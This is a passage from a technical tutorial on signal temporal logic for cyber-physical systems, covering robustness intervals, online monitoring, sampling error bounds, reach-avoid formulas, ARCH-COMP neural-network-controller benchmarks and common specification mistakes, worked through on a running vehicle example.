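| r | 2.3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The value turns negative at t = 2, when the vehicle comes too close, and positive again at t = 5, when it has recovered. Larger formulas require storing more numbers, possibly exponentially many in the length of the formula, but the count does not grow with the length of the trace.

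### The range of robustness still possible

The robust satisfaction interval is the numerical counterpart of the three-valued verdict. It runs from the infimum to the supremum of the robustness values that continuations of the recording could produce. If the lower end is positive, the requirement will hold whatever happens next. If the upper end is negative, the requirement can no longer be satisfied. If the interval spans zero, the verdict is unknown. *pacSTL* (2025) describes such intervals as a three-valued semantics.

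The usual robustness rules extend to intervals. A predicate's interval is a single value at a recorded instant and the full range of f at a future instant. "Not" flips the interval around zero. Minima and maxima apply separately to the lower and upper ends.

For trace A recorded up to t = 4, with no limits on the future:

- □[0,7](h ≥ 0) has the interval (−∞, 0.4]. The vehicle could still crash, but the minimum can no longer rise above 0.4.
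- ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) has the interval [−0.5, ∞). The maximum can no longer fall below −0.5.
- Their conjunction has the interval (−∞, 0.4].

For the first two formulas, clipping would have returned 0.4 and −0.5 as final values, even though 0.4 is only the best possible outcome for "always" and −0.5 is only the worst possible outcome for "eventually".

Knowledge of the system narrows the intervals. A distance can't be negative, so h is never below −1 and g is never above 1. The intervals above become [−1, 0.4], [−0.5, 1] and [−1, 0.4]. A speed limit can narrow them further. At t = 0, the vehicle is 6 m from the goal region and can cover at most 4 m in two seconds, so ◇[0,2](g ≥ 0) is already certain to be violated, with a robustness of at most −2. The basic rules don't detect this because they allow a future sample to have any value in the range of g, however far it is from the last one. Statistical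 prediction can narrow the range still more, but the resulting guarantee holds only with some probability.

Because the rules still evaluate each predicate separately, the computed interval can also be wider than the true range. The formula ◇[5,7](h < 0 ∧ g ≥ 0) requires the vehicle to be in the unsafe zone and the goal region at once, but the two don't overlap. The vehicle comes closest to satisfying it by stopping halfway between their centres, 0.75 m outside both, so no continuation can achieve a value above −0.75. The rules, however, give an upper end of 1 and the verdict "unknown". The interval is still safe to use because it never excludes a possible value, but it may give a definite verdict later than necessary.

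*pacSTL* handles uncertainty about the signal itself with interval arithmetic, giving each predicate a lower and an upper bound. In the earlier example of a clearance estimated from camera images, an estimate of 0.4 m with an error of at most 0.5 m becomes the interval [−0.1, 0.9] m, so the monitor reports "unknown" instead of certifying a vehicle that may be inside the unsafe zone.

As samples arrive, the interval may shrink but never grows, because each sample rules out some continuations and adds none. Once the recording covers the horizon, the remaining continuations cannot affect the result, so only the ordinary robustness value is left. *RRT^η* (2026), a motion-planning paper, argues that both properties hold for an averaged version of robustness.

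### Updating the interval online

The standard online algorithm avoids recomputing the interval from scratch after every sample, which would mostly repeat earlier work. It keeps a list of intervals at each node of the formula's parse tree. It first works out which instants each node needs. For "reach and stay", the root needs only t = 0, the node □[0,2](g ≥ 0) needs t = 0 to 5, and the predicate needs t = 0 to 7. When a sample arrives, the algorithm replaces the entry for that instant at the predicate and then passes any changes up the tree. For temporal operators, it uses Lemire's sliding-window method twice, once for the lower ends of the intervals and once for the upper ends.

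The table below gives the entries for □[0,2](g ≥ 0) at t = 3, 4 and 5, and the resulting interval for the whole formula. Entries for earlier instants are lower and don't affect the result. The two traces are the same up to t = 5.

| Recorded up to | At t = 3 | At t = 4 | At t = 5 | ◇[0,5]□[0,2](g ≥ 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t = 5, both traces | −1.8 | (−∞, −0.5] | (−∞, 0.3] | [−1.8, 0.3] |
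| t = 6, trace A | −1.8 | −0.5 | (−∞, 0.3] | [−0.5, 0.3] |
| t = 7, trace A | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| t = 6, trace B | −1.8 | −0.8 | (−∞, −0.8] | −0.8 |

On trace A, the monitor must wait until the last sample for a verdict, because the vehicle could still leave the goal region. On trace B, the vehicle leaves at t = 6, too late for another two-second stay. The monitor can compute the verdict and even the exact robustness one second before the horizon.

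*mstlo* offers this kind of monitoring alongside simpler modes, and □[0,7](h ≥ 0.5) on trace A shows how they differ. The delayed modes wait until t = 7 to report either the violation or its robustness of −0.1. The eager mode, which gives a yes-or-no verdict as soon as one is certain, reports the violation at t = 3. The interval mode also detects it at t = 3, when it bounds the robustness within (−∞, −0.1], and continues until it has the exact value.

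Early verdicts save simulation time because a simulation can stop once the verdict is certain. The algorithm's developers tested it on an industrial diesel engine model with more than 3,000 blocks, which takes about five seconds to simulate one second. They also added it to CPSGrader, a program that marks students' robot-control exercises by checking simulations for typical faults. Stopping early saved 10 to 20 per cent of simulation time in most experiments, and up to 24 per cent in CPSGrader. Monitoring added less than 1 per cent. In CPSGrader, this overhead was 40 to 80 times smaller than that of recomputing everything at each step.

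How much time an early verdict saves depends on the formula and the behaviour. If a vehicle drives safely, □[0,7](h ≥ 0) can't be confirmed before t = 7, so early verdicts save no time on safety tests of a good controller. For one diesel-engine requirement, the algorithm had to process the whole trace, so it saved no time and added about 0.1 per cent to the running time. In a test on a petrol-engine model, it was certain shortly after 30 seconds that a formula with a horizon of 35 seconds would hold, and its exact robustness was known at 33.5 seconds.

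### What happens between samples

A list of samples is also an incomplete trace, because it omits what happened between them. Trace A's smallest sampled clearance is 0.4 m, but the vehicle can move at 2 m/s and the recorder takes one sample per second. Every instant is within half a second of a sample, so the clearance can be up to 1.0 m lower than at the nearest sample. A sampled margin of 0.4 m therefore does not guarantee that the requirement held between samples.

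Between t = 2 and t = 3, for example, the clearance could fall from 0.6 m to −0.5 m and then rise to 0.4 m. The two changes are 1.1 m and 0.9 m, which together use exactly the 2 m that the vehicle can travel in a second. In general, if two neighbouring samples are a and b, the step is Δ and the clearance changes at a rate of at most L, the lowest possible clearance between them is

(a + b − LΔ) / 2.

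If the vehicle drove in a straight line between these two samples, it came within about 0.36 m of the unsafe zone, so the true minimum can be below 0.4 m without any unusual manoeuvre. Interpolating linearly between the recorded clearances would miss this, because the lowest point of the interpolated graph is always at a sample.

Sampling every 0.25 s reduces the possible loss to 0.25 m. If the smallest sampled clearance is still 0.4 m, the continuous clearance never fell below 0.15 m, so the vehicle provably stayed out of the unsafe zone.

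"Eventually" over a predicate does not need this correction. Trace A has g = 0.3 at t = 5, and each sample is a real instant of the drive, so the vehicle was in the goal region. Including the values between samples can raise the maximum of g but cannot lower it. For the same reason, a sampled violation of "always" is a real violation, as with trace B's clearance of −0.2 m at t = 7.

A sampled failure of "eventually" needs checking, because the vehicle might have visited the goal region between samples. For ◇[0,4](g ≥ 0), the sampled robustness is −0.5. The highest value g could have reached between t = 3 and t = 4 is (−1.8 − 0.5 + 2)/2 = −0.15, so the vehicle missed the deadline.

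A sampled witness is also not enough when "eventually" contains another temporal operator. "Reach and stay" holds on the samples of trace A, where g = 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 from t = 5 to t = 7. But g could have dropped as low as (0.3 + 0.7 − 2)/2 = −0.5 between the first two samples, so the vehicle may have left the goal region and returned.

### From a sampled verdict to a continuous one

Fainekos and Pappas give general conditions for carrying a satisfied formula over from samples to continuous time. The formula must be in negation normal form. Write Δτ for the largest gap between samples. Their first theorem then requires the following:

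1. A known function E limits how far the state can move in a given time. For the vehicle, E(Δτ) = 2Δτ.
2. The gap Δτ is less than a third of the length of the shortest time interval in the formula, so that no window can fall between samples. This excludes single-point intervals.
3. Every interval has an upper limit, and the signal lasts longer than the horizon of the adjusted formula described next. Its last sample comes less than Δτ before the end.
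4. The engineer adjusts the formula by extending every window of "always" and release by Δτ at both ends, and shortening every window of "eventually" and until by the same amount.
5. The adjusted formula has a robustness greater than E(Δτ) on the samples.

If all five conditions hold, the continuous signal satisfies the original formula, but if the fifth fails, the signal may or may not satisfy it. With one-second sampling, the window of □[0,7](h ≥ 0) would extend to t = 8, so a seven-second recording is too short regardless of the margin.

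One of their examples is the signal sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Whenever the signal is at least 1.5 during the first 4.5π units, it must drop to −1 or below between π and 2π units later. The signal changes by at most 3 per unit of time, so E(0.2) = 0.6. The adjusted formula has robustness 0.74, which is enough because it exceeds 0.6.

A second example, for a different formula, adds noise of up to 0.1 and samples every 0.5 units. The noise can make two samples differ by an extra 0.2 however close together they are, which gives E(0.5) = 1.7. The robustness is 1.737, just above 1.7, so the formula passes. Faster sampling would reduce the 1.5 that comes from the signal's motion but not the 0.2 that comes from the noise.

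A second theorem gives a range for the continuous robustness instead of a verdict. It needs a constant sampling step that divides all the time limits in the formula, and it allows single-point intervals. It also needs either a signal longer than the horizon plus one step or a formula whose windows all start at 0. The continuous robustness then differs from the sampled value by at most E(Δτ), provided until follows the convention used here, in which both parts hold at the final instant. For a feedback system whose output had to settle within 0.25 of zero, Fainekos and Pappas computed a sampled robustness of 0.238 and E = 0.049, so the continuous value lies between 0.189 and 0.286. (Only the lower figure is informative, since no robustness for this requirement can exceed 0.25.)

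Both theorems subtract the movement possible in a full sampling step, because they cover arbitrary nested formulas and every instant within one step of a sample. For a plain "always" over a clearance, only the nearest sample matters, and half a step is enough. If the smallest sampled clearance is 0.4 m, the guaranteed margins are:

| Sampling step (s) | Loss over half a step (m) | Margin left (m) | Loss over a full step (m) | Margin left (m) |
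| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | none | 2.0 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before using any of these bounds, an engineer should check whether the numbers in a formula are in seconds or samples. Fainekos and Pappas note that in purely discrete time, an interval such as [1,3] refers to samples, not seconds. If [0,7] is meant in seconds but a tool treats it as samples, then at four samples per second the tool checks only the first 1.75 seconds.

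The bound E comes from the vehicle's top speed, which limits how fast the true clearance can change whatever command a trained controller issues, so retraining the network leaves E unchanged. A learned estimate of the clearance has no such limit and may jump by half a metre between frames while the vehicle barely moves. The sampling bound therefore holds for true distances, but applying it to estimates requires a separate limit on their error.

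When the margin is too small, Fainekos and Pappas suggest either sampling more often throughout or having the monitor adjust the sampling step to the current robustness. For the vehicle, the second option would mean sampling often near the obstacle and less often in open space, where a clearance of 3 m leaves a large margin.

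## Reach-avoid requirements

In the running example, the vehicle must stay out of the unsafe zone and reach the goal region within seven seconds. Engineers call this combination a reach-avoid requirement. The English wording doesn't specify whether the vehicle must keep avoiding the unsafe zone after it arrives, or whether it must stay at the goal. Each interpretation gives a different formula. Traces A and B are identical until arrival, so they are a good test of how the formulas differ.

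### Safe throughout, or safe until arrival

The stricter reading, "safe throughout", is

□[0,7](h ≥ 0) ∧ ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0).

The vehicle must stay out of the unsafe zone for all seven seconds and be in the goal region at some point in that time. The robustness is 0.4 on trace A and −0.2 on trace B.

The more lenient reading, "safe until arrival", is

(h ≥ 0) U[0,7] (g ≥ 0).

Its robustness is 0.4 on trace A and 0.3 on trace B. Trace B passes because its violation comes after arrival.

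Every trace that is safe throughout is also safe until arrival. If h ≥ 0 holds for all seven seconds, it holds from 0 to any instant t′ at which the vehicle is in the goal region, which is all that the until formula requires. Trace B is a counterexample to the converse.

The robustness values are ordered in the same way. Let H be the lowest clearance over the whole seven seconds and m(t′) the lowest clearance from 0 to t′. A minimum over fewer instants can't be lower, so m(t′) ≥ H, and therefore

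min(g(t′), m(t′)) ≥ min(g(t′), H) for every t′.

When we take the largest value of each side over all t′, the left side becomes the robustness of "safe until arrival". The right side becomes the smaller of H and the largest goal margin, which is the robustness of "safe throughout". So the robustness of "safe until arrival" is never lower than that of "safe throughout". On trace A the two are equal because the closest approach, at t = 3, comes before arrival.

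Adding □[0,7](h ≥ 0) to the until formula gives "safe throughout" again, with the same robustness. An engineer can therefore monitor both formulas. If only the until formula holds, the vehicle must have entered the unsafe zone after it first arrived.

With clipping, a recording that stops on arrival can't show this difference, so a controller can pass every such training episode and still produce trace B.

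The right formula depends on the task. For example, an aircraft may have to stay at least 15 m above the ground until it crosses the start of the runway. It must then descend below 15 m, so a formula that required this height throughout would forbid landing. A car that has crossed a junction, however, must still avoid other cars. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) points out that the usual reach-avoid problem does not guarantee that the system stays in the goal or remains safe after reaching it.

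A compromise is to extend safety for a fixed time after arrival, for example while another controller takes over:

(h ≥ 0) U[0,5] (g ≥ 0 ∧ □[0,2](h ≥ 0)).

This has robustness 0.3 on trace A and −0.2 on trace B, because B's handover period includes the violation at t = 7.

### Reach and stay

For a robot that has to charge or unload, passing through the goal region is not enough. "Reach and stay", ◇[0,5]□[0,2](g ≥ 0), requires two uninterrupted seconds there. Its robustness is the best of the lowest goal margins over all two-second windows:

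| Window | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 6 | 5 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace A: lowest g (m) | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Trace B: lowest g (m) | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The results are 0.3 and −0.8. Trace B's best window is from 4 to 6, when the vehicle enters the region and leaves it.

The vehicle must arrive by t = 5 so that the stay fits in a seven-second recording. If the deadline for arrival is seven seconds, the formula should be ◇[0,7]□[0,2](g ≥ 0). Its horizon is nine seconds, so the recording has to be two seconds longer.

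"Reach and stay" has no obstacle constraint, so a vehicle that drives through the unsafe zone and parks at the goal satisfies it. Adding □[0,7](h ≥ 0) gives a formula that implies "safe throughout", which implies "safe until arrival". The robustness values of these three formulas, from strictest to most lenient, are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 on trace A, and −0.8, −0.2 and 0.3 on trace B.

Whether a vehicle can stay in the goal region depends on its speed as well as its position. With the earlier stopping distance of v²/4 metres, a vehicle that enters the region at 2 m/s, heading for the centre, can stop there after 1 m. At 3 m/s it would need 2.25 m to stop, so it would overshoot the region, which is 2 m across, even if it braked immediately.

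A controller for this requirement should therefore aim for a position and speed from which the vehicle can stay in the goal region. *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications* (2023) relates "eventually" and "always" to sets of states from which a system can, or inevitably will, reach a target within a time window. A designer can use such sets to work through a formula from the inside out, first finding the states from which the vehicle can stay in the goal region for two seconds, then those from which it can reach one of these states within five seconds.

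### Sequences, repeated visits, delays and moving obstacles

Suppose the vehicle also has to inspect the obstacle, which means getting within half a metre of the unsafe zone, so h ≤ 0.5. The following formulas add this task, or change when the vehicle must be at the goal:

| Requirement | Formula | Trace A | Trace B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect and reach the goal, in any order | ◇[0,7](h ≤ 0.5) ∧ ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
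| Inspect, then reach the goal within 3 s | ◇[0,4](h ≤ 0.5 ∧ ◇[0,3](g ≥ 0)) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reach the goal, then inspect within 2 s | ◇[0,5](g ≥ 0 ∧ ◇[0,2](h ≤ 0.5)) | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| From t = 3, visit the goal at least every 2 s | □[3,5]◇[0,2](g ≥ 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stay safe until reaching a goal that opens at t = 6 | (h ≥ 0) U[6,7] (g ≥ 0) | 0.4 | −0.8 |

**Sequences.** Nesting one "eventually" inside another puts the tasks in order, because the inner window starts when the first task is complete. Trace B satisfies "reach the goal, then inspect" only by driving into the unsafe zone, since h ≤ 0.5 has no lower limit. Using until for both steps keeps the vehicle safe along the way:

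(h ≥ 0) U[0,4] (h ≤ 0.5 ∧ ((h ≥ 0) U[0,3] (g ≥ 0))).

This formula requires the vehicle to reach the goal after the inspection, and it has robustness 0.1 on both traces. It still permits an additional visit to the goal before the inspection. Adding (g < 0) U[0,4] (h ≤ 0.5) forbids such early visits.

*Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) breaks whole LTL missions into reach-avoid steps. Each step has a starting set, a goal set and a forbidden set, and the vehicle must avoid the forbidden set only until it reaches that step's goal set. For the controllers to work in sequence, the next step must be achievable from every state in the current step's goal set.

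Each step begins when the previous one ends, so if all steps have the same forbidden set, the vehicle avoids it continuously until its final arrival. A mission that repeats a cycle of steps forever has no final arrival, so being safe until arrival at every step means being safe forever. Because the missions are in LTL, the steps have no deadlines.

**Repeated visits.** Trace B satisfies the fourth formula in the table even though the vehicle leaves the goal region before t = 6. Its visit at t = 5 falls within every required window. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), in *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*, give a more realistic example. A surveillance aircraft must gather data from a region every 3 hours, charge at its dock for at least 20 minutes every 2 hours, and always avoid a no-flight zone. With times in minutes and the outer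 "always" covering the whole mission, one way to write this is

□◇[0,180](data) ∧ □◇[0,100]□[0,20](charging) ∧ □¬(no-flight zone).

The limit is 100 rather than 120 because a 20-minute charge has to begin within 100 minutes to finish within two hours.

A vehicle may arrive before the goal opens and wait, as in trace A. In trace B, the vehicle is at the goal at t = 5 but has left by t = 6, when the goal opens, so this visit does not count. Under the convention used here, the until formula requires safety from t = 0, even before the goal opens.

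If the obstacle moves, the clearance becomes h(t) = |p(t) − o(t)| − 1, where p(t) is the vehicle's position and o(t) is the obstacle's centre. The formulas stay the same, but the recorder must now log the obstacle's position at every sample. If the obstacle moves at up to 1 m/s, the clearance can change at up to 3 m/s instead of 2 m/s, so at ten samples per second the possible loss between samples rises from 0.1 m to 0.15 m.

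A moving obstacle also makes "safe throughout" harder to satisfy after arrival. A vehicle parked at the goal is safe if the obstacle is fixed and doesn't overlap the goal region, but it may have to leave again if the obstacle can move into that region.

### The reach-avoid payoff

Control theory has its own score for a reach-avoid task, the reach-avoid payoff. For each candidate arrival time, take the worse of two numbers: the goal margin at that time and the lowest clearance up to then. The payoff is the best of these scores. On the two traces:

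| Candidate arrival time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace A: goal margin | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Trace A: lowest clearance so far | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Trace A: score | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Trace B: goal margin | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
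| Trace B: lowest clearance so far | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace B: score | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The best scores are 0.4 and 0.3, the same as the robustness of "safe until arrival", because the procedure is the robustness rule for "until" put into words. The best arrival time need not be the first. In trace A, the vehicle enters the goal region by t = 5 but scores higher a second later, when it is deeper inside.

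The equivalence is harder to see in print because control theorists often use the opposite signs. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, give both expressions. Their target function is negative inside the target, and their constraint function is negative where the constraint holds, so for the vehicle these functions are −g and −h. Flipping the signs swaps minima and maxima:

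min over s of max( −g(s), max over τ ≤ s of −h(τ) ) = − max over s of min( g(s), min over τ ≤ s of h(τ) ).

Trace A's payoff in this convention is −0.4, and lower is better. Choi and colleagues handle a window such as [6,7] by making the target set empty at all other times.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves a partial differential equation to score a starting state, rather than a single trace as robustness and payoff do. Its value function gives the best payoff that commands can achieve from that state against the worst disturbances. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some control solves the reach-avoid problem from a state exactly when the value there is at most zero. Choi and colleagues require the value to be strictly below zero, so the two criteria differ for states on the boundary, where the value is zero.

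Comparing a trace's score with the best achievable score shows whether a failure is due to the controller or the task. With a four-second deadline, trace A's robustness is −0.5. The vehicle starts 7 m from the goal's centre and 4 m from the obstacle's, and the straight line to the goal's centre passes 0.34 m outside the unsafe zone. A vehicle driving along this line at 2 m/s would reach the centre after 3.5 seconds, with a robustness of 0.34. The task is therefore possible (assuming the vehicle can start at full speed in the right direction), and the controller was too slow. No controller could meet a two-second deadline.

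For a single trace, the robustness of a conjunction is the smaller of its parts' values. The best achievable robustness of a conjunction can be lower than the best achievable value of either part, since different parts may need different commands. If the unsafe zone blocks the only road to the goal, the vehicle can stay safe by parking or reach the goal by driving through the zone, but it can't do both. Checking the safety and goal parts of "safe throughout" separately would miss this conflict.

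The until formula avoids the problem by combining both parts into one task. *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) describes until as constrained backward reachability, with the right-hand formula as the target and the left-hand formula as the constraint. The computation finds states from which the vehicle can reach the target without breaking the constraint on the way.

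Choi and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for two goals with a shared deadline, ◇[0,T]A ∧ ◇[0,T]B. If the goals are 10 m to the left and 10 m to the right of a vehicle that can travel 14 m in the time allowed, it can reach either one but not both, because visiting both would take 30 m of travel. Their method considers every possible order of the goals. For each order, it works backwards from the last goal, shrinking each earlier goal to the states from which the vehicle can still complete the rest. A starting state is acceptable if at least one order works.

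The number of orders grows from 6 for three goals to 120 for five. To make each computation less demanding, Choi and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the value function, with an extra penalty for classifying an infeasible state as feasible. They also assume that the goals and their constraints don't restrict one another, so the method doesn't cover every STL formula.

### What publications mean by reach-avoid

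Authors use similar names for different formulas. Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, define a timed reach-avoid specification as a deadline for the goal together with any number of safety conditions that hold forever:

◇[0,t_max]μ ∧ □ω₁ ∧ □ω₂ ∧ …

This formula expresses "safe throughout" with no end to the safety requirement. Trace B violates it at t = 7, and trace A leaves it undecided. The paper describes such specifications as common in control research and uses them to generate difficult tests, such as obstacles that move to obstruct a four-legged robot. In one of its examples, the goal has no deadline either.

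*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) instead defines "reach-while-stay" as S U G. A system that starts in a given initial set must stay in the safe set S until it reaches the goal set G. It must be in both sets when it arrives, as in the convention used here, but the basic version has no deadline.

In one of Ravanbakhsh's applications, a ducted-fan aircraft must keep hovering. Starting within 0.25 of the desired state, it must reach a smaller ball of radius 0.1 without leaving a safe box. The until formula requires nothing of the aircraft after it enters the smaller ball, so a separate argument must show that it keeps hovering. A "reach and stay" requirement would include the continued hovering.

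In another version, Ravanbakhsh fixes the arrival time T, so the system must be in G exactly at T and in S from 0 to T. Ravanbakhsh's example is a vehicle that drives around an obstacle in 2 time units. Its body fits into a circle of radius 0.25, so S keeps its centre at least that far from the obstacle. In the running example, the clearance h is calculated as if the vehicle were a point. If that vehicle had a radius of 0.25 m, trace A's smallest margin would fall from 0.4 m to 0.15 m.

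Some methods support only some of these formulas. Liu and colleagues train a neural-network controller whose last layer adjusts its commands so that the system satisfies the formula. Their fragment of STL allows conjunctions of "eventually" and "always", but no "until", no "or" and no nested temporal operators. It can express "safe throughout", but it can't directly express "safe until arrival" or "reach and stay".

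An engineer can often substitute a stricter formula. For example, a controller that guarantees "safe throughout" also guarantees "safe until arrival". Similarly, □[5,7](g ≥ 0) implies "reach and stay" and has robustness 0.3 on trace A. However, these substitutes reject some acceptable behaviour, such as an earlier stay.

Requiring one visit in each fixed time window is a weaker substitute for requiring repeated visits. For example, the surveillance aircraft's data requirement could become ◇[0,180](data) ∧ ◇[180,360](data), with further terms for later windows. An aircraft that visits at minutes 0 and 360 satisfies these first two terms despite a six-hour gap. The charging requirement needs fixed time slots because "charge for 20 minutes, starting whenever convenient" is a nested formula. The full surveillance mission, which Liu and colleagues use to motivate their work, is therefore outside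 their fragment.

### A published requirement, written out in full

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition between tools that verify physical systems and their controllers. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe the 12 benchmarks in its category for neural-network controllers. One of them, the navigation task, has a reach-avoid requirement that a robot avoid an obstacle throughout the run and be in the goal region at the end. The description gives times in seconds but no unit for lengths.

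| Part of the benchmark | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| State | position (x, y), heading θ, speed ν |
| Controller | neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained to give a new command every 0.2 s |
| Starting states | x and y each between 2.9 and 3.1, with θ = 0 and ν = 0 |
| Obstacle | the square 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, 1 ≤ y ≤ 2 |
| Goal region | the square −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 |

Two functions are enough for the predicates:

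c = max(1 − x, x − 2, 1 − y, y − 2) and r = min(x + 0.5, 0.5 − x, y + 0.5, 0.5 − y).

The robot is outside the obstacle when at least one of the four terms in c is positive, and inside the goal region when none of the terms in r is negative. The requirement is then

□[0,6](c > 0) ∧ □[6,6](r ≥ 0),

for every trace that begins in one of the starting states. Its horizon is 6 seconds, or 30 commands. The first inequality is strict because the obstacle includes its edge.

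Robustness has the same unit as the robot's position. It can't exceed 0.5, the value of r at the centre of the goal region. Near a corner of the obstacle, c can be smaller than the true distance but never larger, so it is safe to use as a margin.

At the starting position (3, 3), c is 1 and r is −2.5. The straight line from there to the goal's centre goes through the middle of the obstacle, where c is −0.5, so the robot has to go around it. Two of the competing tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved the requirement for all starting states and two differently trained controllers.

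Because the arrival time is fixed at the end of the run, "safe throughout" and "safe until arrival" mean the same thing here. The corresponding formula for the running example, with seven seconds in place of six, has robustness 0.4 on trace A and −1.8 on trace B. A robot that reaches the goal after four seconds but has left it by the sixth fails. A robot crossing the goal region at full speed at t = 6 passes, since the formula does not constrain ν.

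Other benchmarks in the competition contain only part of a reach-avoid requirement:

| Benchmark | Formula | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | □[0,5](distance to lead car − 10 − 1.4 · own speed ≥ 0) | 5 s |
| Unicycle | ◇[0,10](position, heading and speed in the goal set) | 10 s |
| Spacecraft docking | □[0,40](0.2 + 0.002054 · distance − speed ≥ 0) | 40 s |
| CartPole | □[8,10](cart position, pole angle and angular velocity within ±0.001) | 10 s |

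The docking benchmark limits the spacecraft's approach speed, with a lower limit at shorter distances, but doesn't require docking. A spacecraft that kept its distance for 40 seconds could satisfy the requirement. At the nearest starting position, (70, 70), the limit is about 0.403 and the highest starting speed is about 0.396, so the margin is small from the start.

The quadrotor benchmark is harder to translate. The drone must bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, "with a time horizon of 5 s", but the description does not specify when it must have settled or how long it must stay. The most direct translation, ◇□(0.94 ≤ altitude ≤ 1.06), checks only the final instant of a trace that ends at 5 seconds, so a drone that is still climbing through the range at that moment satisfies it. The CartPole requirement avoids this ambiguity by allowing 8 seconds to settle and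 then checking the next 2 seconds.

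## Formulas that do not say what their author meant

Training, verification, testing and monitoring all start from a formula, and their results apply only to that formula. If the formula doesn't express what the engineer meant, even a correct proof shows only that the system satisfies the wrong requirement. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites Leveson's observation that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than implementation errors.

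One such mistake is writing "safe until arrival" for a task that needs "safe throughout". Other mistakes are harder to notice because the formula looks like a word-for-word translation of the English.

### Rules that never apply

Suppose the vehicle should slow down near the obstacle: whenever the clearance is below 0.3 m, it must slow to under 0.5 m/s within one second. With v for speed, this is

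□[0,6](h < 0.3 → ◇[0,1](v < 0.5)).

Trace A satisfies this formula regardless of its speed. Its clearance never falls below 0.4 m, so the "if" part is false at every sample, which makes the implication true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

The problem does not show in the robustness value. The implication's robustness is the larger of h − 0.3 and the robustness of the slowing-down part. Since h − 0.3 is never below 0.1, the whole formula has robustness of at least 0.1, even if the vehicle cannot brake. If the vehicle had passed the obstacle at full speed with 5 m of clearance, the robustness would be at least 4.7, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of excellent braking.

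Trace B satisfies the formula too, although it ends inside the unsafe zone. Its clearance is below 0.3 m only at t = 7, and the outer window stops at t = 6.

A monitor can detect vacuity by evaluating the "if" part on its own. In this example, ◇[0,6](h < 0.3) has robustness −0.1 on both traces, so the rule never applied. A more general check replaces the suspicious part with "false" and evaluates the formula again. The result here is □[0,6](h ≥ 0.3), which is still true, so the requirement to slow down did not affect the verdict. Over a large set of tests, it helps to count how often the rule applied. If a controller passes 1,000 tests but comes within 0.3 m in only three of them, only those three tested its braking.

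When a formula passes vacuously, because its triggering condition never occurs, it may still say what its author meant. A rule meant for emergencies may never be triggered if a good controller always keeps its distance, so someone has to judge each vacuity warning.

### A missing "always", a late limit and no limit

The earlier recovery requirement, □[0,5](h < 0.7 → ◇[0,2](h ≥ 1.5)), has robustness −0.1 on trace A. Without the □[0,5], the formula covers only t = 0, when the vehicle is 3 m from the unsafe zone, and its robustness rises to 2.3. The vacuity check detects this mistake because the "if" part is false at t = 0.

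It doesn't catch an interval that is too long. In the slowing-down example, suppose the vehicle is heading straight for the obstacle at 2 m/s when the clearance drops below 0.3 m. If it brakes immediately at 2 m/s², it needs 0.75 seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s and covers 0.94 m in that time. It has obeyed the rule but is well inside the unsafe zone. A vehicle that takes the whole second allowed can cover 1.44 m, so the rule would have to apply from about 1.5 m. The error is in the numbers in the English requirement, which the formula translates correctly.

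If ◇ has no time limit, the length of the recording becomes the deadline, at least in tools that treat the end of the recording as the end of the behaviour. Trace A violates ◇(g ≥ 0) if the recording stops at t = 4 and satisfies it if the recording stops at t = 5. A vehicle that takes an hour to reach the goal passes an hour-long test. Software can easily catch the missing limit by computing the formula's horizon, which is infinite if any operator lacks a time limit.

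### Requirements that exclude each other

Suppose one engineer requires at least 1 m of clearance throughout, and another requires an inspection from within half a metre of the unsafe zone:

□[0,7](h ≥ 1) ∧ ◇[0,7](h ≤ 0.5).

At the moment of inspection, the two margins h − 1 and 0.5 − h add up to −0.5, so at least one is −0.25 or lower, and no trace can have a robustness above −0.25. A vehicle that keeps a constant clearance of h = 0.75 m reaches this maximum. A solver can determine from the formula alone that no trace satisfies it.

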